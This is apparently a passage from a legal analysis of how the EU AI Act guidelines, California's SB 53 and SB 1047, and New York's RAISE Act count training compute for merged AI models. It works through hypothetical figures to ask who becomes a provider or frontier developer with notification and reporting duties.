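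The answer matters less at 10^23 than at 10^25, because the lower figure is only an indication. Under paragraph 20, a model below 10^23 is still general-purpose, exceptionally, if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and a model above it is not if it lacks that range. For example, the Commission treats a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech as out of scope. Recital 98 also associates generality with at least a billion parameters and training on a large amount of data, and both parents here fit that description. A merged model that can write, translate and answer questions about as well as its parents is therefore probably general-purpose, however its compute is counted.

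### The margin of error

Paragraph 123 sets the margin of error at 30 per cent of the figure that the provider reports. A reported 7 × 10^24 FLOP can therefore mean an actual figure between 4.9 × 10^24 and 9.1 × 10^24, which is below the threshold throughout. A reported 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP can mean an actual figure between 8.4 × 10^24 and 1.56 × 10^25, a range that includes the threshold. The provider should also document its method, its assumptions and any remaining uncertainty.

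The margin covers uncertainty about the size of the runs. It does not help a provider decide which runs to count, and that decision accounts for the entire difference between 7 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25.

Adding several parents does not increase the percentage error, because if the estimate for every run is within 30 per cent, so is their sum. Getting estimates that accurate is harder when somebody else trained the models. In its questions and answers on the guidelines, the European Commission lists computational resources among the contents of the technical documentation that providers keep for the authorities. For the documentation meant for companies that build on a model, it lists intended tasks, technical specifications and training data, but does not mention compute.

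Open-source models without systemic risk can be exempt from both sets of documents, so someone who merges downloaded models may have to use outside estimates of their training compute. Even Epoch AI's most confident estimates can be wrong by a factor of three.

### Notifying the Commission

Under Article 52(1), as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a model's provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, once the model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities or it becomes known that it will. Whether a person who merges other companies' models becomes a provider depends separately on how much compute the modification took.

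The European Commission expects the notification to give the estimated compute to two significant figures, along with the estimation method and any approximations the provider made because it lacked precise information. The Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* directs developers to submit notifications through EU SEND, a platform for confidential documents.

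These rules assume a long training run. Recital 112 explains that providers plan such runs and allocate computing resources in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. The Commission asks them to estimate the total before pre-training starts. With a merged model, most or all of the compute was used before the merge, which itself takes minutes.

The parents' training runs are complete before the merge, so a provider with good records can work out the total compute in advance. The two-week notification period could then begin when the provider settles on the parents of the model it intends to release. Trial merges that it never releases should not trigger the duty to notify, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

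A model can also cross the threshold after release. Suppose a company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, fine-tunes a copy with another 2 × 10^24 and merges the copy back into the original. The Commission would consider the result the same model, now with a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Paragraph 31 therefore tells providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute throughout the model's lifecycle. This goes further than recital 111, which refers only to activities before deployment, although releasing the updated version could count as a new deployment.

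If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can still classify the model as having systemic risk and impose a fine. The provider's duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition. In the worked example, a provider that counted the base model's compute once and sent no notification could face these consequences if the Commission, and ultimately the Court, counted it twice.

### Contesting the presumption

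Crossing 10^25 FLOP does not prove that a model has high-impact capabilities. Under Article 52(2), the provider can argue in its notification that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The provider must produce the evidence for this.

The Commission suggests supporting the arguments with actual or forecast benchmark results and details such as the model's architecture, size and training data. It will not accept safeguards as an argument, because it believes a model with safeguards still poses the risks they address. It then considers whether the arguments manifestly call the presumption into question, based partly on how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold.

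The provider of a merged model has some advantages in this procedure. It can test the finished model the day it is made, whereas a company planning a large training run can only forecast its model's scores. The standard also rises over time, because each model is compared with the most advanced models at the date of notification. By July 2026 a handful of models had passed 10^26 FLOP, more than eight times the 1.2 × 10^25 in the example. If a merged model crossed the threshold only because its base model's compute was counted twice, its provider could reasonably argue that it was far from the leading models, unless tests showed otherwise.

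Double counting might then take up the provider's time and add paperwork without leading to a lasting classification. But the duties for systemic-risk models apply while the Commission considers the arguments, and end only when it informs the provider that it has accepted them. If it rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. Even after an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, which could happen if a later merge made the model much more capable.

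### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also classify a model with less than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic-risk model. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, if it finds, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. According to the AI Act Service Desk, a model's level of autonomy and its use of tools can be decisive. A merged model with equivalent capabilities or impact could therefore be classified as a systemic-risk model even under a counting rule that gives it a low total.

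When the Commission designates a model, the provider's duties begin only once the Commission informs it of the decision, whereas crossing the 10^25 FLOP threshold can trigger them before the model is released. The Commission must also find the model among the nearly two million on Hugging Face alone, and by then other people may have downloaded the weights and merged them again. The provider can request a reassessment after six months, but must give objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision.

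## When the person who merges models becomes a provider in the EU

A merged model's compute total helps determine which duties apply, and the AI Act makes the provider responsible for meeting them. The provider is whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. The AI Act Service Desk confirms that the rules for general-purpose models cover no other role. If the person who merged the models does not count as the provider, they have none of these duties, even when the merged model's total is above a threshold.

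Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even if it is free. The European Commission gives uploading a model to a public repository as one example. A hobbyist who shares merges might argue that this is not a commercial activity, and the Commission's examples do not make clear when sharing a model counts as one.

It is harder to tell whether someone who starts from other people's models has developed a new one. Recital 97 says that general-purpose models can be "modified or fine-tuned into new models", but the Act sets no conditions for when that happens. In its guidelines, the Commission tries to set conditions for downstream modifiers, meaning people who change a general-purpose model and are neither its original provider nor acting on that provider's behalf.

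### The one-third test

Under paragraph 62 of the guidelines, a downstream modifier counts as a provider only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk. The European Commission took this idea from its Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, under which an existing product can count as new after an important overhaul.

A modification's training compute indicates a significant change if it is more than one third of the original model's. For the 5 × 10^24 FLOP base model in the earlier examples, the threshold is about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

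Some modifiers cannot be expected to know the original's compute and cannot estimate it either. For them, paragraph 64 substitutes a fixed figure:

- if the original is a model with systemic risk, one third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- for any other general-purpose model, one third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP

The test is usually stricter when the modifier doesn't know the base model's training compute. The 5 × 10^24 FLOP base is below the systemic-risk threshold, so its fallback threshold is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, one-fiftieth of a third of its real compute. Fine-tuning it with 10^24 FLOP would use thirty times the fallback threshold, even though it would be under the threshold for a modifier who knew the base's total. But a modifier who can find the model's size and how much data it was trained on can usually estimate the total with the 6PD formula, and then the fallback does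 not apply.

The Commission made the test relative because the compute needed for training depends on the size of the model. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters takes seventy times as much compute as fine-tuning one with 1 billion on the same documents. In a relative test, the parameter count cancels out, so a modifier exceeds the threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. If both models were originally trained on 12 trillion tokens, the threshold is 4 trillion for each.

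An earlier draft instead used the same threshold for every general-purpose model, about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, proposed it in April 2025 in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. A modifier of the 70-billion-parameter model would have reached that threshold after training on about 7 billion tokens, and a modifier of the small one only after 500 billion.

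The European Commission set the fraction at a third because it expects a modification of that size to change the model noticeably and to involve a lot of new data. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission also expects the modification to change that risk more than the original provider could reasonably have foreseen. It offers no measurements to support the figure and accepts that few modifications reach it today.

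### What counts as the modification in a merge

The test is designed for one original model with some added training. A merge combines at least two originals, often with no added training, so both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction are debatable.

Take the two parents from the first worked example, one fine-tuned on mathematics and the other on Japanese, and treat the mathematics model as the original. Its training compute is 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The modification could then be any of three quantities:

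- the merge arithmetic, about 1.4 × 10^11 operations for two models with 70 billion parameters
- the Japanese model's full training compute, 6 × 10^24
- only the training that the Japanese model does not share with the mathematics model, 10^24

The original could also be the base model that both parents came from. The modification would then be the two fine-tuning runs combined. The table gives the results as percentages of the original's compute. The first row assumes that each fine-tuning run took 1 per cent of the base model's compute, which is more typical than the 20 per cent in the worked example.

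| Parents | Arithmetic only | Second parent in full | Second parent's unshared training | Both fine-tuning runs, against the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared base, 1% fine-tuning | about 0 | **100%** | 1% | 2% |
| Shared base, 20% fine-tuning | about 0 | **100%** | 17% | **40%** |
| Unrelated, equal compute | about 0 | **100%** | **100%** | no shared base |

The figures in bold are above one third.

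Counting the second parent's training compute in full is the weakest of these readings. Someone who fine-tunes a model on a few thousand examples and averages the result with the original has barely changed it, yet the modification would count as 100 per cent of the original model's training compute.

The wording favours counting only the compute used to average the weights. Paragraph 63 refers to the compute "used for the modification", and the modifier did nothing else. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines also use the narrower definition of training compute, and paragraph 121's instruction to include the parent models' compute does not apply to that definition.

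Counting only the unshared training best fits the purpose of the test. If the modifier had fine-tuned the mathematics model directly on the Japanese data, the modification would have taken about 10^24 FLOP, or 17 per cent. A merge adds the same training by another route, so it makes sense to give it the same figure. Of the three measures, only this one distinguishes a merge of near-identical siblings from a merge of unrelated models.

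If the Commission adopts the arithmetic reading, no merge will reach the one-third threshold, however much it changes the model. A result near zero would therefore not show whether the change was significant. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could rely on paragraph 62 instead and compare the merged model with its parents. A mathematics model that becomes fluent in Japanese through merging has arguably undergone a significant change in capabilities, however little compute the merge used.

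Fine-tuning raises a milder form of the same problem. Technology's Legal Edge, a blog written by lawyers, reported that institutions had fine-tuned open models on fairly small datasets and quickly and materially changed the models' capabilities.

The Commission's guidelines do not rule out that an ordinary merge could make someone a provider, but its shorter explanations leave less room for this. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original model's compute. A reader who relied on that page would conclude that an ordinary merge never makes anyone a provider, but the guidelines are fuller and more careful.

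### Which parent is the original

When the parent models were trained with different amounts of compute, the result can depend on which one is treated as the original. Suppose someone merges a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which has systemic risk, and an unrelated model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The merge adds 20 per cent to the original's training compute if the first model is the original, and 500 per cent if the second is.

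The guidelines don't specify which parent to use. The largest is the most natural choice, because the test is meant to identify models that differ greatly from anything a provider has already documented and assessed. But a merge that takes 90 per cent of its weights from the smaller parent may behave much more like that one. The modifier could also apply the test to each parent and treat the merged model as new only if it is a significant change from all of them. This approach fits the test's purpose best, though the guidelines don't require it.

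Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis of the guidelines, notes that they do not specify whether one modifier's successive changes count cumulatively, and advises modifiers to keep a running total. Suppose a modifier starts with the 6 × 10^24 FLOP mathematics model and merges in three of its siblings, one at a time, each with 10^24 FLOP of its own fine-tuning. Counting only unshared training, the three merges add 17, 14 and 12.5 per cent to the compute of the model as it stood before each one, but together they add 50 per cent to the compute of the model the modifier started with.

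The fallbacks replace a missing figure only for the original model's compute, not for the modification's, because a person who fine-tunes a model knows how much compute that took. But someone who merges two downloaded models may know neither parent's total. If the unshared training counts as the modification, the modifier has to estimate it from whatever the second parent's developer has published. Even a sibling with only 5 × 10^22 FLOP of fine-tuning would exceed the lower fallback of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

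### Two parents below 10^25

A merged model can cross the systemic-risk threshold even if neither parent did. Suppose a base model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and two developers each fine-tuned it with another 1.2 × 10^24. Each parent has a total of 9.2 × 10^24, so neither provider has had to assess systemic risks. A merge of the two has 1.04 × 10^25 even if the shared base is counted only once, which is over the threshold.

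The person who makes this merge stays below the one-third threshold on the more plausible readings. The compute for the second parent's unshared training is 13 per cent of the first parent's training compute, and the compute for the two fine-tuning runs together is 30 per cent of the base model's.

*Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) describes two ways a modifier could become the provider of a model with systemic risk under the April 2025 draft. If the original model already had systemic risk, the modification had to use more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If it did not, the combined compute of the original and the modification had to exceed 10^25 FLOP, and the modifier had to know the original's compute or be reasonably expected to know it.

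The AI Office explained that without the second condition, nobody would have assessed the risks, since the original model was below the threshold and its provider had no duty to do so. That condition would have covered a developer who fine-tuned one of the 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP parents with 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP more. It is less certain that it would have covered the merge, because if the modification is only the merging arithmetic, the sum stays at 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

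The July guidelines contain no such clause. Their paragraphs on modifiers and systemic risk cover only original models already classified as having systemic risk. The European Commission did not say in the guidelines why it dropped the cumulative condition.

Article 51 still applies, however, and it classifies models regardless of who made them. A footnote in the guidelines lists crossing the 10^25 threshold and modifying a systemic-risk model as separate triggers for notification. The merged model's classification in the example therefore calls for a notification, but it is unclear whether the model has a provider to send one.

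The providers of the parent models are poor candidates to be the merged model's provider. They did not make that model or put it on the market, and they may not know it exists. The person who merged the models fits the Act's definition of a provider fairly well, because they produced a model and released it under their own name. But under paragraph 62, a modifier is a provider "only if" the change is significant.

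Crossing the threshold seems to be a significant change in systemic risk in itself, because the law presumes that risk only above the threshold. On this reading, the person who releases the merged model must notify. Guidelines cannot remove a duty that the Act imposes, and otherwise nobody would be responsible for a model with presumed systemic risk. Until the Commission or the Court of Justice confirms this reading, though, a modifier could reasonably read the July text the other way. The merged model has only 13 per cent more compute than either parent, and the Commission removed the clause that would have made crossing the threshold decisive.

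When two unrelated parents each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the merged model has 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the second parent's unshared training is 100 per cent of the first's. If unshared training is the right measure, the modifier passes the one-third test and is the provider of a model above the threshold.

### Merges by the original provider

The one-third test does not apply when a company merges versions of its own model, because paragraph 23 treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. This includes work that others do on the provider's behalf. When it is unclear who made a change, for instance because a customer fine-tuned the model through the provider's online service, the European Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights.

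Under the draft, a provider's own modifications could create a distinct model if they used more than a third of the relevant threshold. The final text dropped this rule. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), which compares the two versions, says the original provider's later development is "never a new model".

According to the AI Act Service Desk, companies change their models constantly after release and often market a heavily retrained version under a new name, and the AI Office has not found a good boundary between relevant and irrelevant changes. The Office therefore treats all versions from one provider's pre-training run as one model "for now", to provide legal certainty.

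The same weights can carry different legal obligations depending on who merges them. If the company that trained the 5 × 10^24 FLOP base model makes the mathematics and Japanese versions itself and merges them, it remains the provider. It must keep the model's documentation up to date and add the new training to its compute total, bringing it to 7 × 10^24 FLOP. An outsider who makes the same merge from downloaded copies may have no obligations.

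Paragraph 23 is harder to apply when a company merges models from two of its own pre-training runs, because the merged model descends from both. This could affect deadlines. The Service Desk accepts that the grace period for models already on the market before August 2025 may cover a version released today, but the guidelines do not specify which date applies if one parent comes from an old run and the other from a new one.

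A company that merges a downloaded model into its own is in a simpler position. It is a downstream modifier of the downloaded model, but it is still the provider of its own, so it already has the duty to document the result and monitor its compute.

### The duties of a modifier who becomes a provider

Under Recital 109, the duties of someone who modifies or fine-tunes a general-purpose model cover only that change. The modifier adds information about the change to the existing technical documentation, and the copyright policy and public summary of training content need to cover only the data used in the modification. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

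The documentation for a merge could be short, listing the parent models, the method and the proportions. The rules on data are harder to apply. If the modification is only the merging arithmetic, it used no data and there is nothing to summarise. If it includes the second parent's training, the modifier must describe data that another developer collected, and may have only that developer's public summary to work from. This is a practical reason to count only the arithmetic as the modification, or at least to let the modifier refer to the parents' summaries.

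If the merged model qualifies for the open-source exemption from documentation, the modifier does not need to appoint a representative either. The copyright policy and the summary are still required.

A modifier who becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk gets no such relief. The European Commission requires full compliance with the systemic-risk duties when someone modifies a systemic-risk model enough to become its provider. They include:

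- notifying the Commission
- testing the model, including with adversarial tests that try to provoke dangerous behaviour
- assessing and reducing systemic risks
- tracking and reporting serious incidents
- protecting the model and its hardware against theft and intrusion

The July text does not address the duties of someone who merges two models below the threshold into one above it. In the draft, the AI Office said that such a modifier would have to do a new assessment of the whole model, using any available information about the original. The same should hold under the final text, since nobody can test for systemic risk in a modification alone. Any dangerous abilities in a merged model may come from either parent or from the combination.

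Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a person with almost no turnover could be fined up to €15 million, though the Commission must consider the circumstances of each case.

### Changes that nobody has to document

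Most merges will probably fall below the one-third threshold, and it is unclear who must document them. Orrick's lawyers argued that if a modification creates no new model, no one in the supply chain might update the documentation, even though training on new data can change a model's biases and risks. They inferred that the original provider remains responsible by default. But the Act does not require modifiers to tell that provider what they changed.

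Orrick recommended dealing with this by contract. A provider could require its licensees to report modifications, allow audits and cover any resulting fines. Such terms suit a commercial licence between two companies but are a poor fit for merges, because people who merge models usually download them under open licences. A provider who adds restrictive terms may also lose the exemptions for open-source models. Finally, a merge has at least two original providers, and no rule divides the responsibility between them.

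Orrick saw one exception, drawn from the Blue Guide, for modifiers who release the result under their own name or trademark. If that is right, most people who publish merges are already providers, since they normally name the merged model and upload it to their own account. But people who fine-tune models do the same, so under this exception the one-third test would rarely determine who is a provider, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's approach.

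The Commission defends the high threshold as proportionate. Its FAQ says that the vast majority of developers should be able to build on existing models without excessive regulatory burden. A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that many European businesses modify models instead of developing their own, and that those making small changes should not be "unduly burdened".

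This is a good reason not to impose a provider's full duties on everyone who averages two files, but it doesn't justify exempting everyone from recording which models they merged, which would take a few minutes. A merge can also change a model substantially while using little compute.

The AI Office published a longer FAQ in 2026, which CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* described as clarifying how duties shift with the level of modification and control over the resulting system. The FAQ repeats the one-third test and its fallbacks but does not mention merging. The office now prefers to settle such questions through what the AI Act Service Desk calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it discusses a provider's practices with the provider directly. These dialogues can help a company that already knows it is a provider, but they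 are unlikely to reach someone who has merged two downloaded models and has no reason to think the Act applies.

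## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Like the EU, California uses separate tests to classify a merged model and to determine its maker's duties. SB 53 defines a "frontier model" and a "frontier developer", and only developers have duties. Both definitions use a threshold of 10^26 operations, but the first applies it to the model's training and the second to the computing power a particular person used. SB 53 does not mention merging. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now defines both terms in almost the same words, so nearly all the same questions arise there.

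### What counts towards 10^26

Section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. That total includes computing for "the original training run" and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

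On a broad reading, the count covers all the training in a model's lineage, no matter who did it. The first paragraph describes the model without saying who trained it. In the second, the words "the developer applies" cannot sensibly limit the original run, because nobody applies an original training run to a model that already exists. People who modify a "preceding" model have often obtained it from someone else, and in that case "the original training run" most naturally means the run that produced the preceding model. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes the count as cumulative compute from initial training and later modifications, but does not discuss runs by different companies.

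On a narrow reading, a developer counts only its own compute. The second paragraph refers to "the developer" as if one company did both the original run and the later changes, as is usually the case for the largest models. The Legislature's findings give this reading some support because they state a wish to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

The broad reading of this definition is stronger. The narrow reading limits "the original training run" in a way the paragraph does not, and the separate definition of a frontier developer already protects small companies.

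A literal reading can also give a result between the two, counting the original run regardless of who did it but later fine-tuning only if "the developer" applied it. Suppose a company trains an open base model with 9.6 × 10^25 operations, two other developers each fine-tune it with 3 × 10^24, and a fourth party merges the results. The broad count is 1.02 × 10^26, just above the threshold. If "the developer" means only the person who merged the models, the fine-tuning is excluded and the count is 9.6 × 10^25, just below it. But "the developer" could equally mean whoever made each change, which brings the count back to 1.02 × 10^26 and fits better with the first paragraph.

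### Whether a merge is a material modification

SB 53 does not define "material modifications". Merging models takes too little compute to affect the count, but the phrase matters because it connects a modified model to its original training run.

Averaging two models changes nearly every weight and can add new skills, so in ordinary language it is a material modification. However, courts often limit a general phrase at the end of a list to things that resemble the listed examples. The examples here, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, are forms of training, and a merge is not. Still, the Legislature chose "modifications" rather than the narrower "training", and the second paragraph introduces its list with "shall include", which does not exclude other compute. Even if a merge is not a material modification, the parents' training can count under the first paragraph.

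The maker of a merged model could argue instead that nobody trained it, but that argument goes too far because it would exclude every plain merge from the law, even one between two of the most capable models in the world. A foundation model must, by definition, be "trained on a broad data set", so a model that nobody trained would not qualify.

The word "material" may also exclude small contributions, for which the European guidelines have no cut-off. If a developer mixes 1 per cent of an unrelated model into another and the result behaves the same, the change is arguably immaterial, and the unrelated model's training compute would not count.

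### Two preceding models

The second paragraph refers to one original run and one preceding model, but a merge has at least two parents. Courts ordinarily read a singular noun in a statute as covering the plural. On that reading, a model merged from two unrelated parents of 6 × 10^25 operations each counts as 1.2 × 10^26, above the threshold.

A strict reading of the singular would treat one parent as the preceding model and the merge as a modification of it. The other parent's training would then count only if it was computing "for" that modification. It plausibly was if the company trained the second model to merge it into the first. If the second model was a separate project, its training would not plausibly count, and the total would stay at 6 × 10^25, the same as under the largest-parent rule. The paragraph does not specify which parent to treat as the preceding model, which is a good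 reason to prefer the plural reading.

SB 53's singular phrase "the original training run" is more helpful when the parents share a base. Suppose the base took 5.5 × 10^25 operations and each of two parents took another 5 × 10^24. Counting each run once gives the merged model 6.5 × 10^25, while adding the parents' totals gives 1.2 × 10^26. The phrase naturally describes the base's training run, the only original run behind both parents. SB 53 therefore gives clearer support for counting a shared base once than the European guidelines do, although the Legislature probably did not choose the wording with merges in mind.

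### Who is a frontier developer

A frontier developer is a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on it to meet the threshold. Someone who only merges downloaded models is unlikely to meet either condition, because merging is not training and uses almost no compute.

*More on SB 53*, a critical newsletter post written shortly before the bill passed, argues that the compute condition requires the person, "not someone else", to have used the 10^26 operations, so people who fine-tune or otherwise build on another company's model have no obligations. A reader objects in a comment that this limit does not appear in the bill. The reader quotes the paragraph on the compute count and asks why someone who fine-tunes a model would not have to include its original training run.

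The definition of a frontier developer requires that the person used the computing power being counted, and someone who downloads a model uses its weights, not the chips that trained it. There is still a reasonable textual argument for counting the original run toward that person's compute. The definition refers to the "technical specifications" for a frontier model, which include the paragraph that counts the original run, so one could measure the person's compute in the same way as the model's.

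The structure of the definition also supports this reading. If training a frontier model were enough to meet the definition, the compute condition would add little, and courts try to give every part of a statute some effect. This argument is not conclusive, because the words "intends to use" would still give the condition some effect by covering large training runs that have started but not finished. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, provides more direct evidence. It describes the bill's targets as developers "who harness an extraordinarily high amount of compute power" and have large revenues.

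SB 53's definition of a frontier model is therefore best read more broadly than its definition of a frontier developer, so a merged model can be a frontier model without making anyone a frontier developer.

### An outsider's merge and a laboratory's merge

Suppose an outsider downloads and merges two unrelated open models, each trained by a different company with 6 × 10^25 operations. In a second case, a laboratory trains both models itself and then merges them.

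| | Outsider | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Model's count, broad reading | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Model's count, narrow reading | about 0 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Compute the person used | about 0 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Is it a frontier model? | On the broad reading only | Probably |
| Is the person a frontier developer? | Probably not | Probably |

In the outsider's case, the companies that trained the parents are not frontier developers either, unless they qualify through other models, because each used 6 × 10^25 operations and neither made the merged model. Nobody has to publish a report about the merged model or tell the state about accidents. Further training by the outsider would not necessarily change this. If the outsider trains the merged model with another 10^25 operations, the broad count rises to 1.3 × 10^26 and the outsider has trained a frontier model, but with only a tenth of the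 compute that the definition of a frontier developer requires.

The same gap can arise without a merge. If one company trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25, the model's total is 1.1 × 10^26, but neither company has used 10^26. Cooley notes that later training can push a model over the threshold even if the original run did not. However, a person becomes a frontier developer only if they used enough of that compute themselves.

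The laboratory's position is different because it used all 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It could object that it used them to train two other models, but the definition does not require the laboratory to have planned the merge when it trained the parents, and the merged model has had no other training. Before or when it releases the model, the laboratory would have to publish a transparency report that gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions.

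The result is less clear when the two parent models come from different companies in one corporate group. SB 53 adds affiliates' revenues together to decide whether a developer is large, but its compute test mentions only "the person". Under that test, a company that merges its sister company's model with its own may therefore have used only 6 × 10^25 operations. New York's act defines "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert, so the two companies could count as one if they planned the work together. SB 53's definitions have no equivalent.

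### Merges by a company that is already a frontier developer

The duty to publish a transparency report applies when "a frontier developer" deploys "a new frontier model". It does not explicitly require the developer to have used 10^26 operations on that particular model. Suppose a company that has already trained its own model with 3 × 10^26 operations merges the outsider's two open models and releases the result. The company is a frontier developer because of its earlier model, and the merged model counts as a frontier model on the broad reading. The company would therefore have to publish a report, while the outsider could release identical weights without one.

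Whether the duty applies to this company depends on whether the model's compute count is read broadly or narrowly. The choice of reading makes no practical difference to the outsider unless the broad reading also extends to the definition of a frontier developer.

SB 53 also requires a report for "a substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model, which could cover a merge that includes the company's own frontier model. The act does not define this phrase or explain how it differs from a "material" modification. Instead, large developers must describe, in the safety framework they publish, how they decide when a change is substantial enough to need a report. AGORA's copy of the act gives no compute figure for a substantial modification, so a merge that uses almost no compute can still qualify.

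### Criticism of the rules on third-party changes

*More on SB 53* argues that the phrase "substantially modified version" does not specify who made the modifications. If an unaffiliated person alters an open model, its original developer may not know about the change, or may be unable to get information from an anonymous modifier. The post warns that the developer could still be fined, and proposes a sentence stating that changes by unaffiliated third parties create no new reporting duties. The Legislature did not add such a sentence to the transparency provisions.

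The concern seems overstated for transparency reports. Only the frontier developer that deploys the modified version must publish a report, and deploying a model means making it available to a third party. A company that released one of the parent models has not made the merged model available.

Incident reports are a more serious problem. A frontier developer must report critical safety incidents involving "its frontier models", including a loss of control that causes death or injury, within 15 days of discovering them. SB 53 does not settle whether a merge that contains a company's released model is still one of "its" models. The merge may also matter before any incident, because a large developer's framework must cover foreseeable catastrophic risks from deployment. For a company that publishes weights, those could include risks from what others will foreseeably do with the weights.

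When New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she wrote in a memo that a developer reporting an incident with a model modified by an unaffiliated third party may describe the limits of its knowledge (reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). This wording implies that original developers might sometimes report on models other people had changed. The later amendment's section on incident reports does not include the memo's sentence about modified models. A different provision lets large developers argue in a dispute that somebody else was responsible for a harm, but it does not determine who must file the report.

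### What SB 1047 did with derivatives

California's Legislature had passed a more detailed scheme, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He asked in his veto message whether regulation should depend on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks. As Pistillo and Villalobos describe the bill, a "covered model" was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model also produced a covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

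SB 1047 also defined "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies of a covered model, copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations, copies combined with other software, and copies with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning". The last category fits merging well, so the bill gave a merge that included a covered model a legal status without anyone having to calculate its compute.

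The table compares the two laws in four cases, on the assumption that every model and modification also met SB 1047's cost tests. It uses the broad reading of SB 53 for models and the narrow reading for developers.

| Case | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider fine-tunes a 2 × 10^26 model with 4 × 10^25 | New covered model | Frontier model, but outsider is not a frontier developer |
| Outsider merges a 2 × 10^26 model with a smaller one | Probably a covered model derivative | Frontier model, but outsider is not a frontier developer |
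| Outsider merges two 6 × 10^25 models | Not a derivative, because neither parent is covered | Frontier model, but outsider is not a frontier developer |
| One company trains a 8 × 10^25 model and fine-tunes it with 3 × 10^25 | Covered only if the two runs add up | Frontier model and frontier developer |

The main provision missing from SB 53 is a clear point at which responsibility for a modified model can pass to someone new. Under SB 1047, an outsider who fine-tuned a model with enough compute created a new covered model. The threshold was 3 × 10^25 operations, close to a third of 10^26, but it was fixed, whereas the European Commission's one-third test varies with the size of the original model. SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning, so an outsider must use 10^26 operations of their own before responsibility can pass to them, however powerful the original model.

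The change helped by creating a single compute count that expressly includes fine-tuning, even when the starting model is below the threshold. Developers also no longer have to value their compute in dollars, which could have given the same training run a different status as chip prices fell. People who share modified copies have less to work out because the derivative categories are gone.

Neither law handles the merge of two 6 × 10^25 models well. SB 1047's derivative categories began with a covered model, so they could not apply to a merge that crossed the threshold only by combining smaller parents. An earlier draft of SB 1047, from May 2024, also covered models trained with enough compute that they could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024. That test still depended on training compute and would not have settled whose training counts.

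### New York's definition after the 2026 amendment

Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers that they would amend it. The amending bill was introduced on 6 January 2026 and she signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The bill, published by the New York State Senate, repealed and replaced the act's original text. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) take effect on 1 January 2027. They define a frontier model and a frontier developer in almost the same words as California's law, including "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", but add a definition of "person" that can cover companies acting together.

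New York's original definition of a frontier model also covered some models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as one if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The amendment removed this clause. The clause would not have covered an ordinary merge anyway, because it applied to a form of supervised learning in which a larger model helps train a smaller one. But it was the only part of the definition under which a model could qualify because its parent did, without anyone adding up their compute.

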